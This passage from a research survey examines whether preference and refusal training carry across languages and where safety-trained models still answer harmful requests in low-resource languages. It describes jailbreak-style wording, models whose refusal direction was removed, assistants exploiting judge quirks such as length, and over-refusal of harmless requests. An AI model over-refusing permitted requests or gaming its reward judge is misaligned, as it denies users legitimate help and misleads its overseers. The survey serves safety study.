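*Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers some evidence from newer models, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers picked the features most specific to toxic English text and used them, unchanged, to detect toxic text in 12 other languages. The features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. When the researchers selected features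 separately for each language, the selections overlapped most in the middle layers. These results fit a partly shared concept, but detecting toxic text is easier than explaining why a model writes it, and the researchers changed nothing inside the models in this test.

Intervention studies are also moving beyond toxicity to social bias. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lowers the activations of neurons linked to bias and measures the effect in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The effect depends on how the researchers select the neurons, which is another reason for caution about any list of neurons as short as 36.

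### Predicting which languages benefit

English training helped mGPT least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suspected that transfer depends on how similarly the model represents English and the other language, and they measured this similarity with a sentence-retrieval test. They took 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language and computed a vector for each prompt at each layer. For each prompt in Korean, for example, they looked for the English prompt with the most similar vector. Retrieval accuracy is the share of prompts matched to their correct translation, averaged over the layers.

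Across languages, retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity, measured here by each prompt's most toxic continuation. The correlation was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2. So toxicity tends to fall more in languages that the model aligns well with English.

The correlation of 0.73 is based on only seventeen data points, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.39 to 0.90 by the standard approximation. At the lower end, retrieval would explain only 15% of the variation between languages, against 54% at 0.73. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the languages as independent. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, Dutch, Swedish and German are all related, and they rank at the top of both scales. If those seven counted as one data point and the correlation stayed the same, the interval would widen to between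 0.24 and 0.93. The other three models don't add much independent evidence, since the researchers tested them on the same languages with the same classifier.

A correlation also can't show whether alignment itself or one of its likely causes improves transfer. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and they also have the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. More text could improve both retrieval and transfer without either one causing the other. Perspective could also be less accurate in those languages. It could help to train a model to align Hindi more closely with English, without showing it additional toxic text, and see whether English DPO then works better in Hindi.

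### Judges trained in another language

Preference training can also use a separate reward model, which learns from human ratings or preference pairs to give each answer a score r(x, y). For pairs, the usual loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which has the same form as the DPO loss. Developers then train an assistant to write answers that score well, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Best-of-n doesn't change the assistant's weights, so if it improves answers in one language using a reward model trained in another, the reward model's scoring has transferred.

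Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, fine-tuned models in a target language, then guided them with a reward model trained in a different language. They tested summarisation in six languages and dialogue in three. In the best cases, people preferred the guided model's answers to the unguided model's more than 70% of the time. One form of guidance, best-of-n, generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across all 30 pairings of different languages for summarisation, it won 58.8% of comparisons on average, as judged by Google's PaLM 2, where 50% would mean no improvement. Translating the reward model's training data into the target language gave 57.5%.

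A judge trained in another language sometimes did better than one trained in the assistant's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a judge picks up quirks, such as favoring particular words, which an assistant writing in the same language can exploit. The direct evidence for this is slight, since word counts alone explained almost as much of the variation in judges' scores in other languages (63%) as in their own (65%).

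Preference training may also transfer something cruder than a sense of quality, such as a preference about length. Some of the dialogue judges were less accurate than a rule that looked only at which answer was longer, and they agreed with that rule 73% of the time, compared with the 57% expected from their accuracy alone. A preference about length works in any language, so it could account for part of the gain.

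Wu and colleagues also tried to predict which pairs of languages would transfer well. They tested 123 features of grammar and sound, and none was a significant predictor after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, four were significant, fewer than the six expected by chance. The amount of pretraining text didn't predict the best source languages either. This last result only weakly contradicts the retrieval result, because the study had little chance of detecting such a pattern with six languages that all have plenty of text.

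In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate judge on each version. In all four languages, judges trained on English did better on average than judges trained on the target language. In Korean, for example, the judges built on Llama 3.2 3B picked the better answer 71.6% of the time after English training and 67.3% after Korean training. Comparing their gains over the 50% expected from guessing gives a transfer ratio of about 1.25.

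The non-English pairs were translations, which added errors to the data those judges learned from, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that English is a better language for learning Korean preferences. English judges also weren't always more accurate. On Chinese chat, they were 11 to 14 points less accurate than the Chinese ones.

Hong and colleagues also compared the last layer's vectors for the same text in five languages. Training on Korean made these vectors more alike than training on English did, but the judges trained on Korean were worse. Having similar vectors for translations is therefore not enough for good judgement, and may even be a sign that the model has lost distinctions it needs.

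### Broader preferences and newer models

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) studied a broader preference than toxicity. They trained Aya 23 8B for general helpfulness, using ranked answers to 50,000 prompts. They compared DPO with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that here used a reward model to score answers. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original on 200 prompts per language. The figures below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

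| Training | English | Languages outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | +18.5 | +2.0 |
| RLOO, English only | +9.0 | +7.0 |
| DPO, five languages | +22.0 | +3.8 |
| RLOO, five languages | +25.0 | +19.4 |

English-only DPO hardly transferred. Even with 22 test languages, the margin of sampling error is nearly three points either way, so the true gain could be zero. The training was gentler than Li and colleagues', with β = 0.5 and a lower learning rate, but it still produced a clear gain in English. Perhaps the model mostly learned what a polished English answer looks like. RLOO transferred better, especially with five training languages, so the method and the mix of languages both seem to matter.

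More recent studies usually include the target languages in training. *mR3* (2025) trains its reward models on multilingual data and uses them for DPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) pairs English preferences with translations into languages that include Swahili and Bengali. These designs may make better assistants, but they provide less evidence about what carries over from English alone.

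In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) use English preferences only to train the reward model that scores answers. Two models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each of seven European languages. The reward model picked a good and a mediocre answer from each set, and the models were then trained on these pairs with DPO. A separate AI judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in all seven languages, in 54% to 66% of comparisons. Another AI judge found smaller gains, and none for the Aya model in Danish or English.

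EuroLLM also improved slightly on standard tests in three languages outside the DPO training set, by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers lowered the scores by 5 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's better results to the contrast between good and bad answers, but the supervised runs used a learning rate 40 times as high, which could explain much of the drop.

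An English-trained judge may favour some languages over others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that some reward models give equivalent answers higher scores in English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which compares AI judges across 22 languages, reports the opposite bias. For DPO, either bias is harmless if it is constant and both answers in a pair are in the same language. If the judge adds 2 points to every Danish answer, the better one still wins by the same margin.

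Mistakes in ranking don't cancel out like this. *CM-Align* (2025) argues that rewards carried over from another language are unreliable enough to produce poor training pairs. Zhang and colleagues' judge picked the better of two answers 88% of the time on average across 23 languages. If the training pairs were equally hard to judge, about one in eight would have taught the model the wrong preference.

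## Does teaching a model to refuse in one language make it refuse in others?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then decline it. Early work found little transfer of refusal between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) used DPO to train refusal in 12 European languages and found a lot of transfer, but also some serious gaps.

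Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 14 categories of harm. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language from the same list of categories and styles, so the Latvian requests are not translations of the English ones. This makes RefusEU a better test of a shared concept of harm than a translated dataset would be. Each request comes with a refusal, which is the better answer, and an answer that complies. A researcher checked 1,200 of these pairs using machine translation and found every refusal safe and valid.

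To leave room for improvement, Krasnodębska and colleagues started with public versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other developers had stopped from refusing by removing the refusal direction. They trained each model on 2,889 English pairs or on the same number in all 12 languages, then tested it on 1,400 other requests per language. Two automatic classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o mini settled their disagreements. The table gives harmful-answer rates for some of the languages.

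| Language | 8B, before | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 languages | 70B, before | 70B, English only | 70B, all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
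| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 57.3% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

In the 8B model, training only in English worked slightly better on average than training in all 12 languages, although the paper's text describes the 12-language training as best for both models. In the 70B model, training only in English left large gaps in Slovenian and Slovak, which training in all 12 languages nearly closed.

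### Calculating the transfer ratio

The researchers also trained separate copies of the 8B model on each language alone, which supplies all three numbers for a transfer ratio. Lower rates are better here, so the improvement is the fall in the rate:

transfer ratio = (B − S) / (B − T)

For English to Latvian, B is the Latvian rate before training, S the rate after English training and T the rate after Latvian training:

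(53.9 − 6.2) / (53.9 − 8.1) = 47.7 / 45.8 ≈ 1.04

For Latvian to English:

(74.7 − 35.0) / (74.7 − 0.9) = 39.7 / 73.8 ≈ 0.54

English training transferred almost completely to every other language, with ratios from 0.94 for French to 1.07 for Portuguese. Transfer varied much more when the training was in other languages. After French training, the harmful-answer rate in the other 11 languages averaged 3.7%, close to the 2.7% after English training. It averaged 16% after Lithuanian training and 22% after Latvian training.

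The two trained models differ by about 27 answers out of 1,400, and Latvian training didn't work especially well even in Latvian, so the ratio of 1.04 doesn't mean that English training is better than Latvian training for teaching a model to refuse in Latvian.

The gap between 1.04 and 0.54 is harder to explain. The formula for a single small training step is symmetric, so a first step on Latvian should help English as much as an equal step on English helps Latvian. The asymmetry must come from later in training, from the optimiser's adjustments to individual weights, or from the way harmful answers respond to changes in the error. Perhaps the model processes Latvian less reliably and fits the Latvian examples partly through cues that occur only in Latvian. Whatever the cause, a low ratio in one direction doesn't show that two languages use separate weights.

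Krasnodębska and colleagues report that refusal transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. But for all four of these languages, training in English worked better than training in the related language. The Polish rate, for example, was 3.9% after Czech training and 2.0% after English training. Latvian and Lithuanian are also related, yet the Lithuanian rate was 18.0% after Latvian training, compared with 3.4% after English training.

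### Is English training enough?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English isn't enough to ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. This is compatible with so many ratios being close to 1, because the conclusion applies an absolute standard. A model that gives harmful answers to one in five harmful requests in Slovenian isn't safe in Slovenian, however much worse it was before. The conclusion rests mainly on the 70B model, since the 8B model's rates of harmful answers after English training were low in every language.

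The case for strong transfer rests on the size of the change. Even in Slovenian, the 70B model's worst language, training on 2,889 English pairs cut the rate of harmful answers from 73.3% to 19.8%, a 73% reduction. A developer deciding whether to release the model should care about the remaining 19.8%, but the reduction is more informative about shared concepts.

The 70B model has no proper transfer ratios because English was the only single language the researchers trained it on. Using the 12-language run for T gives ratios of about 0.74 for Slovenian and 0.82 for Slovak. These probably understate transfer, since the 12-language run had 12 times as many pairs. Some differences between runs may also be noise. After training on every language except English, including Polish, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 8.3% of Polish requests, about four times the rate after training on English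 alone.

A more basic problem is that a model can reach a low harmful-answer rate by refusing everything. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so we can't calculate refusal selectivity. They did give the models 50 everyday writing tasks per language. In the six languages they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), the 70B model's average score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.2 to 3.5 out of 5 after English training. Some columns of these scores are identical to columns of the fluency scores, so there may be copying errors.

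Another study adds to the concern about excessive refusal. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, to test a public 8B model trained on RefusEU. Eight of those nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, are absent from RefusEU. The model gave almost no harmful answers in any of them, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the non-English requests. This could be broad transfer, or the model could be refusing nearly everything.

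Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages. On one test set, the model's rate of harmful answers outside English fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but its rate of refusing closely matched harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Subsequent DPO training lowered that refusal rate only to 19.8%.

### Did the models learn to refuse, or start refusing again?

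The RefusEU models had already learned to refuse once, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 to do so, and removing one direction leaves most of the effects of that training in place. DPO on English pairs may therefore have repaired a mechanism that had previously worked in many languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) fits this explanation. It reports that removing a direction computed from English requests weakened refusal in every language tested, so a single repair might also restore refusal in all of them.

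The training data makes a repair especially plausible in the 70B model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals and the modified 70B model wrote the compliant answers, so each pair in effect contrasted an answer from before the modification with one from after it. The researchers then trained the modified model to prefer the refusals.

If DPO only restored the old mechanism, harmful-answer rates should return to roughly those of the unmodified Llama models. The 8B model's rates fell much lower. In Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 34.6% of requests originally and 6.2% after refusal removal and English DPO. DPO must therefore have done more than restore the mechanism, though the extra effect may only be practice with this type of request, because the training and test requests came from the same generator. In some languages, the 70B model gave harmful answers more often after English DPO than it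 did originally. Its Slovak rate was 2.4% originally and 13.5% after English DPO, which is consistent with incomplete restoration.

A repair would still be evidence for a shared mechanism, since English examples could hardly restore refusal in Slovenian if Slovenian used an entirely separate one. But it wouldn't show that English examples can create a shared mechanism, because Meta's much larger training may have already created it, possibly with examples in several languages.

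A better test would start from a base model, which has had pretraining but no instruction or safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues gave the same refusal training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. They then tested both versions on translated harmful requests in 59 languages, and the two gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate, 1.5% and 1.4%. The model apparently didn't need earlier safety training to learn to refuse.

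That comparison doesn't show transfer, however, because most of the test languages were also in the training data. The researchers tested transfer separately, using the 16 languages that they had left out, and reported those results only for instruction-tuned models:

| Model | 43 training languages, before | 43 training languages, after | 16 other languages, before | 16 other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
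| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The three models improved almost as much in the new languages as in the ones they had trained on. But all three had already had safety training, so the evidence that refusal transfers comes from different runs than the evidence that a model can learn it from scratch. Training on a language also didn't always reduce harmful answers in it. Olmo's harmful-answer rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, one of the training languages.

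Even a base model may already refuse requests before fine-tuning. On OR-Bench, a test of mostly harmless requests, the base version of Qwen3.5 refused 28%, while the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 refused 2% to 3%. Qwen3.5's pretraining text may have contained many examples of assistants refusing. Researchers would need a base model that rarely refuses, English-only training, and tests with both harmful and harmless requests to settle whether English examples can teach refusal in other languages.

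### Refusing in the wrong language

After English-only training, the 8B RefusEU model often replied in a different language from the request. It replied in Slovak to only 23% of Slovak requests, down from 74% before training, and in German to 45% of German requests, down from 88%. In Spanish and Portuguese, it replied in the user's language more than 99% of the time, and the 70B model did so in nearly every language.

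This is surprising because English preference pairs don't reward the choice of English, but the DPO loss also doesn't directly limit the probability of an answer outside the pair, such as an English refusal of a Slovak request. English data can't be the whole cause, because training on German pairs alone left only 17% of replies to German requests in German, and training on all 12 languages left 22% of replies to French requests in French.

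The 8B model may have reached its low rate in Slovak largely by switching to English, the language in which it was trained to refuse. This would still be evidence that it recognised harm in Slovak text, provided it didn't respond the same way to harmless Slovak requests. It would be weaker evidence that the model had learned to write refusals in Slovak.

After training, harmful answers made up 3.6% of all replies to Slovak requests, and 23.4% of the replies were in Slovak. If every harmful answer was in Slovak, about 15% (3.6 / 23.4) of the Slovak replies were harmful, compared with 62% of all replies to Slovak requests before training. So English training probably reduced harmful answers written in Slovak too, unless the requests that still got Slovak replies were unusually easy to refuse. This upper limit of 15% is close to the 70B model's 13.5%, so switching languages might explain why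 the smaller model looks safer in Slovak.

Whether an English refusal counts as a success depends on the purpose of the test. In the RefusEU study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers about 1% of the time, the lowest rate among the released models, but it replied in Polish to only 15% of Polish requests. It nearly always gave the same short refusal in English. This protects against misuse, but it doesn't tell a Polish speaker who can't read English why the model won't answer.

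### When refusal training fails or backfires

Safety training has transferred much less well in other experiments. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, gave small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models supervised safety training in English alone or in English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian and made some of them less safe. In the RefusEU experiment, by contrast, English training cut the rate of harmful answers in Italian from 64.3% to 2.9%.

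The language barrier may not be the main reason for the difference. Wu and Brandao found that adding Italian examples didn't solve the problem. Bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods, while changing the prompt generally helped. Supervised training may have been a poor way to make these small models safer. The models also started with their refusals intact, so training could improve them less than it could the RefusEU models, and could more easily make them worse.

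Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, found that the same English training could work in one model and fail in another. They trained only a small set of neurons they had linked to refusal, using supervised examples either in English alone or in English and other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, English-only training lowered the average harmful-answer rate on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and multilingual training lowered it to 2.3%. The paper gives Qwen3 8B's original rate as 15.2%, but its columns for two tests appear to be swapped, which would make the rate 22.8%. English-only training didn't improve on either figure, leaving the rate at 23.4%, while multilingual training lowered it to 8.3%. English-only training did help Qwen3 on AdvBench-x, another set of translated harmful requests.

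Training on a safer model's answers can even make a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, a study first presented in 2025, collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. They then fine-tuned three smaller models to imitate the replies, a technique called distillation. On MultiJail, o1-mini itself had a harmful-answer rate of only 3.1%, but all three students' rates rose:

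| Model | Before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen3 held up when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, but Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of adapters gave a similar result, 19.8%.

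The replies themselves seem to have caused much of the damage. Another model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as borderline replies, which discussed a sensitive subject but avoided anything dangerous. A student that imitates such replies may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen3 became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. This is evidence against reading the first result as a failure of transfer, especially since four of the ten training languages were also in the test.

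The models were tested on Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data, and their results differed. Llama's harmful-answer rate fell by about 3 percentage points. Qwen3 gave fewer unintelligible or irrelevant replies, but its harmful answers rose by about as much as those replies fell. It had apparently looked safer before training because it was bad at these languages. Successful transfer can therefore raise the harmful-answer rate if the ability to write a coherent answer is what transfers.

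### Models that reason before refusing

For models that reason before answering, the language of the reasoning also matters. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that refusal may be determined at any point in the chain of thought. If a model reasons in English about a Korean request, as Dobler and colleagues' models often did with puzzles, refusal may be determined during the English reasoning. English safety training would then help with Korean requests the model could understand, even if it couldn't reason about harm in Korean.

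A model that reasons in the user's language is a harder test of transfer. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a small project from January 2026, Al Sahili trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model of this kind on about 1,000 safety examples that include reasoning. One copy was trained on the original English examples, another on versions with only the requests translated, and a third on versions with both the requests and the reasoning translated. An AI judge then scored how often each copy's replies were safe in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

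| Training | Safe replies, StrongREJECT test | Safe replies, JBB test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English requests and reasoning | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English-only training achieved about two thirds of the improvement that the fully translated examples did. Translating the requests added 14.5 points on one test and 7.8 on the other, while translating the reasoning, whose value Al Sahili emphasises, added only 1 to 2. The fully translated examples often improved results in English as well, so part of their advantage may come from extra or more varied training data. For this model, at least, English-only training seems to have fallen short mainly because it lacked harmful requests in other languages, and less because the reasoning was in English.

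## In which languages do safety-trained models still answer harmful requests?

Even after safety training, language models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages, which have little text on the web. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, traces this finding to 2023, when researchers found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Newer studies measure the gap for individual languages, testing models as their developers released them.

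### The same requests in 26 languages

Three of these studies use a test set called PolyRefuse, which first appeared in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. The researchers collected harmful English requests from three existing datasets and harmless ones from a fourth, then used Google Translate to put them into 13 other languages. They gave three models 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the answers back into English, and had an automatic classifier, WildGuard, decide which answers were refusals. Compliance rates in eight of the 14 languages were:

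| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

With 572 requests, chance should move a rate by no more than about four percentage points, so it doesn't explain the Yoruba result. But a result in one language isn't enough to tell whether low-resource languages in general have this problem.

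*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more languages and tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance was higher in languages with less data and software. On a common 0-to-5 scale of these resources, English scores 5, Belarusian 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1. Compliance wasn't consistently lower in languages with more speakers, since Yoruba has about nine times as many as Belarusian but a higher compliance rate.

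Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) conducted the widest survey, in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, tested the same three models as the original study, and measured how often the models refused harmless requests as well. They grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

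| Languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 87.9% | 1.1% | 86.8 |
| 7 medium-resource | 78.9% | 1.7% | 77.2 |
| 6 low-resource | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |

The drop between the high and medium groups is modest, and most of it occurs in the last six languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Refusal of harmless requests stays fairly low even in those six, at 9.8%, or 6.5% without Yoruba.

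The models behind these averages differ widely. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests, Llama 38.6% and Qwen 22.9%. Gemma also refused 1.0% of harmless requests in Swahili, a better result overall than Llama's in Japanese, where it refused 57.0% of harmful requests and 0.6% of harmless ones. Safety in a language therefore depends on the model, so a developer can't rely on another model's results for that language.

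Measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests also changes which languages look worst. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages. But it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so its selectivity was 3.7 points. In Amharic it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one.

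Similarity to a better-resourced language doesn't always lead to more refusals. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, and the smaller Qwen model refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, yet the larger one refused only 8% in Tajik. This may be because Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian uses the Arabic one. Belarusian, which had a much higher refusal rate than Tajik, is close to Russian and shares its alphabet. This explanation is only a guess from two pairs of languages, and the studies used different judges.

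The gap also appears in at least one commercial model. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with requests that reflect West African settings. The model refused about 90% of them in English but only 35% to 55% in West African languages, with the lowest rate in Igala, a Nigerian language. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 14 requests, so each one changes the rate by about seven percentage points. Still, a drop from about 13 refusals to between five and eight is hard to attribute to chance.

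### Errors in translating and judging

A bad translation could make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and a model that didn't refuse it would look less safe than it is. To check, Aziz and colleagues translated the requests back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals, from 0 to 100. Harmful requests scored 92.1 in Amharic and 90.3 in Thai, but the three models refused on average 29% of the Amharic requests and 82% of the Thai ones. Translation quality, at least as this check measures it, can't explain that difference.

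The check has limits, because a request can sound unnatural in Amharic and still translate back into good English. In a similar check in the original PolyRefuse study, Yoruba scored 72.4, while the ten other reported languages all scored above 81, so some of the high compliance in Yoruba may come from poor translations. Ivanova read through the new translations with a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, but isn't a native speaker of any of the three languages and was least confident about Bashkir.

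The choice of judge can matter more than either of these checks suggests. The original study and the 23-language study tested the same models on the same translated requests, but the first had WildGuard read English translations of the answers, while the second had GPT-4o mini judge them. Refusal rates for harmful requests came out as follows:

| Model and language | WildGuard, via English | GPT-4o mini |
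|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 70.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 17.1% | 20.8% |

For Gemma, the gap between English and Yoruba is 56 points in one study and 31 in the other. Other settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, may explain part of the difference between the studies. Refusal is much weaker in Yoruba in both, but some of the rates differ by more than 20 points from one study to the other.

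A judge that works through English may miss a garbled refusal in Yoruba because the translation no longer looks like a refusal, or it may mistake a confused reply for one. People checked 600 of GPT-4o mini's decisions in the six low-resource languages and counted 127 refusals, while GPT-4o mini had counted 146. If it overcounted by the same proportion on harmful requests alone, the true refusal rate in these languages would be about 38%, not 43.9%. But the checkers also had machine translations of the answers, so they may have made some of the same errors.

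### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

A compliance rate counts every answer that isn't a refusal, including answers that are off-topic or make no sense. In Belarusian, Ivanova's model failed to refuse about 24% of harmful requests, but WildGuard judged only about 16% of the answers harmful. The difference may be larger in languages that a model writes badly. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. It also reports that models' success at following instructions drops by 20 points in low-resource languages.

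Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, recorded refusals and harmful answers separately. Their test, CompositeHarm, has 280 English requests and translations into five Indian languages, which fluent students checked and corrected. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B, with a larger Llama model as the judge. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
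|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

On this test, the models complied more often in English (60.7%) than in Hindi (56.2%), although they gave slightly fewer harmful answers in English. In Gujarati they complied 78.0% of the time, more than three times the rate of harmful answers. The compliance rate can therefore greatly overstate how much harmful material a model produces, and it can misrank languages by harmfulness.

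The large "neither" group was as large in English as in Gujarati, and larger in English than in Hindi or Marathi, so these figures don't support Shukla and colleagues' description of it as a safety failure that grows outside English. Their English refusal rate was only 39.3%, so the different setup explains most of the apparent "complete collapse" of refusal they describe in Indian languages, which they base on a comparison with rates above 80% for European languages in another study. The rate of harmful answers in Gujarati and Kannada, more than four times the English rate, is better evidence of a real gap.

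### Which languages count as low-resource

Researchers draw the line between high- and low-resource languages in very different places. Polish is high-resource under Aziz and colleagues' rule, but Krasnodębska and colleagues classed it as low-resource in their refusal training experiment. Moving only Polish into Aziz and colleagues' low-resource group would raise that group's average refusal rate from 43.9% to about 50%. Ivanova argues that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, although the PolyRefuse study also gave Polish and Thai as examples of languages with fewer resources.

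English preference training worked in Latvian, another language that Krasnodębska and colleagues called low-resource. That result is compatible with very weak refusal in Amharic or Tajik, for which models have far less text to learn from.

### Does the gap depend on the type of harm?

Half of the requests in CompositeHarm use wording designed to get around a model's safety training, and the other half describe harmful situations more plainly. Shukla and colleagues report that translating the requests increased harmful answers more for the first half. They conclude that changes in sentence structure break safety training faster than changes in meaning do.

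The evidence for this is weak, because the paper gives no separate rates for the two halves. It also reports that the plainer requests mostly led to irrelevant or invented answers. Those requests come from a test built for models that can also see images, so some may make little sense without an image. A low rate of harmful answers to them therefore doesn't show that the models recognised the harm.

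A clearer difference comes from IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Some requests, which native speakers helped to write or check, concern local risks such as religious and ethnic tensions. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 6.0% of the requests, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. Gemma's lowest refusal rate on PolyRefuse was 54.9%, in Burmese, so the kind of request probably matters more here than the language. Many PolyRefuse requests are blunt demands for help with a crime, while IndoSafety also covers misleading information and excessive trust in chatbots. A careful answer to those requests can be safer than a refusal, so the low refusal rates don't necessarily mean that the models gave harmful answers.

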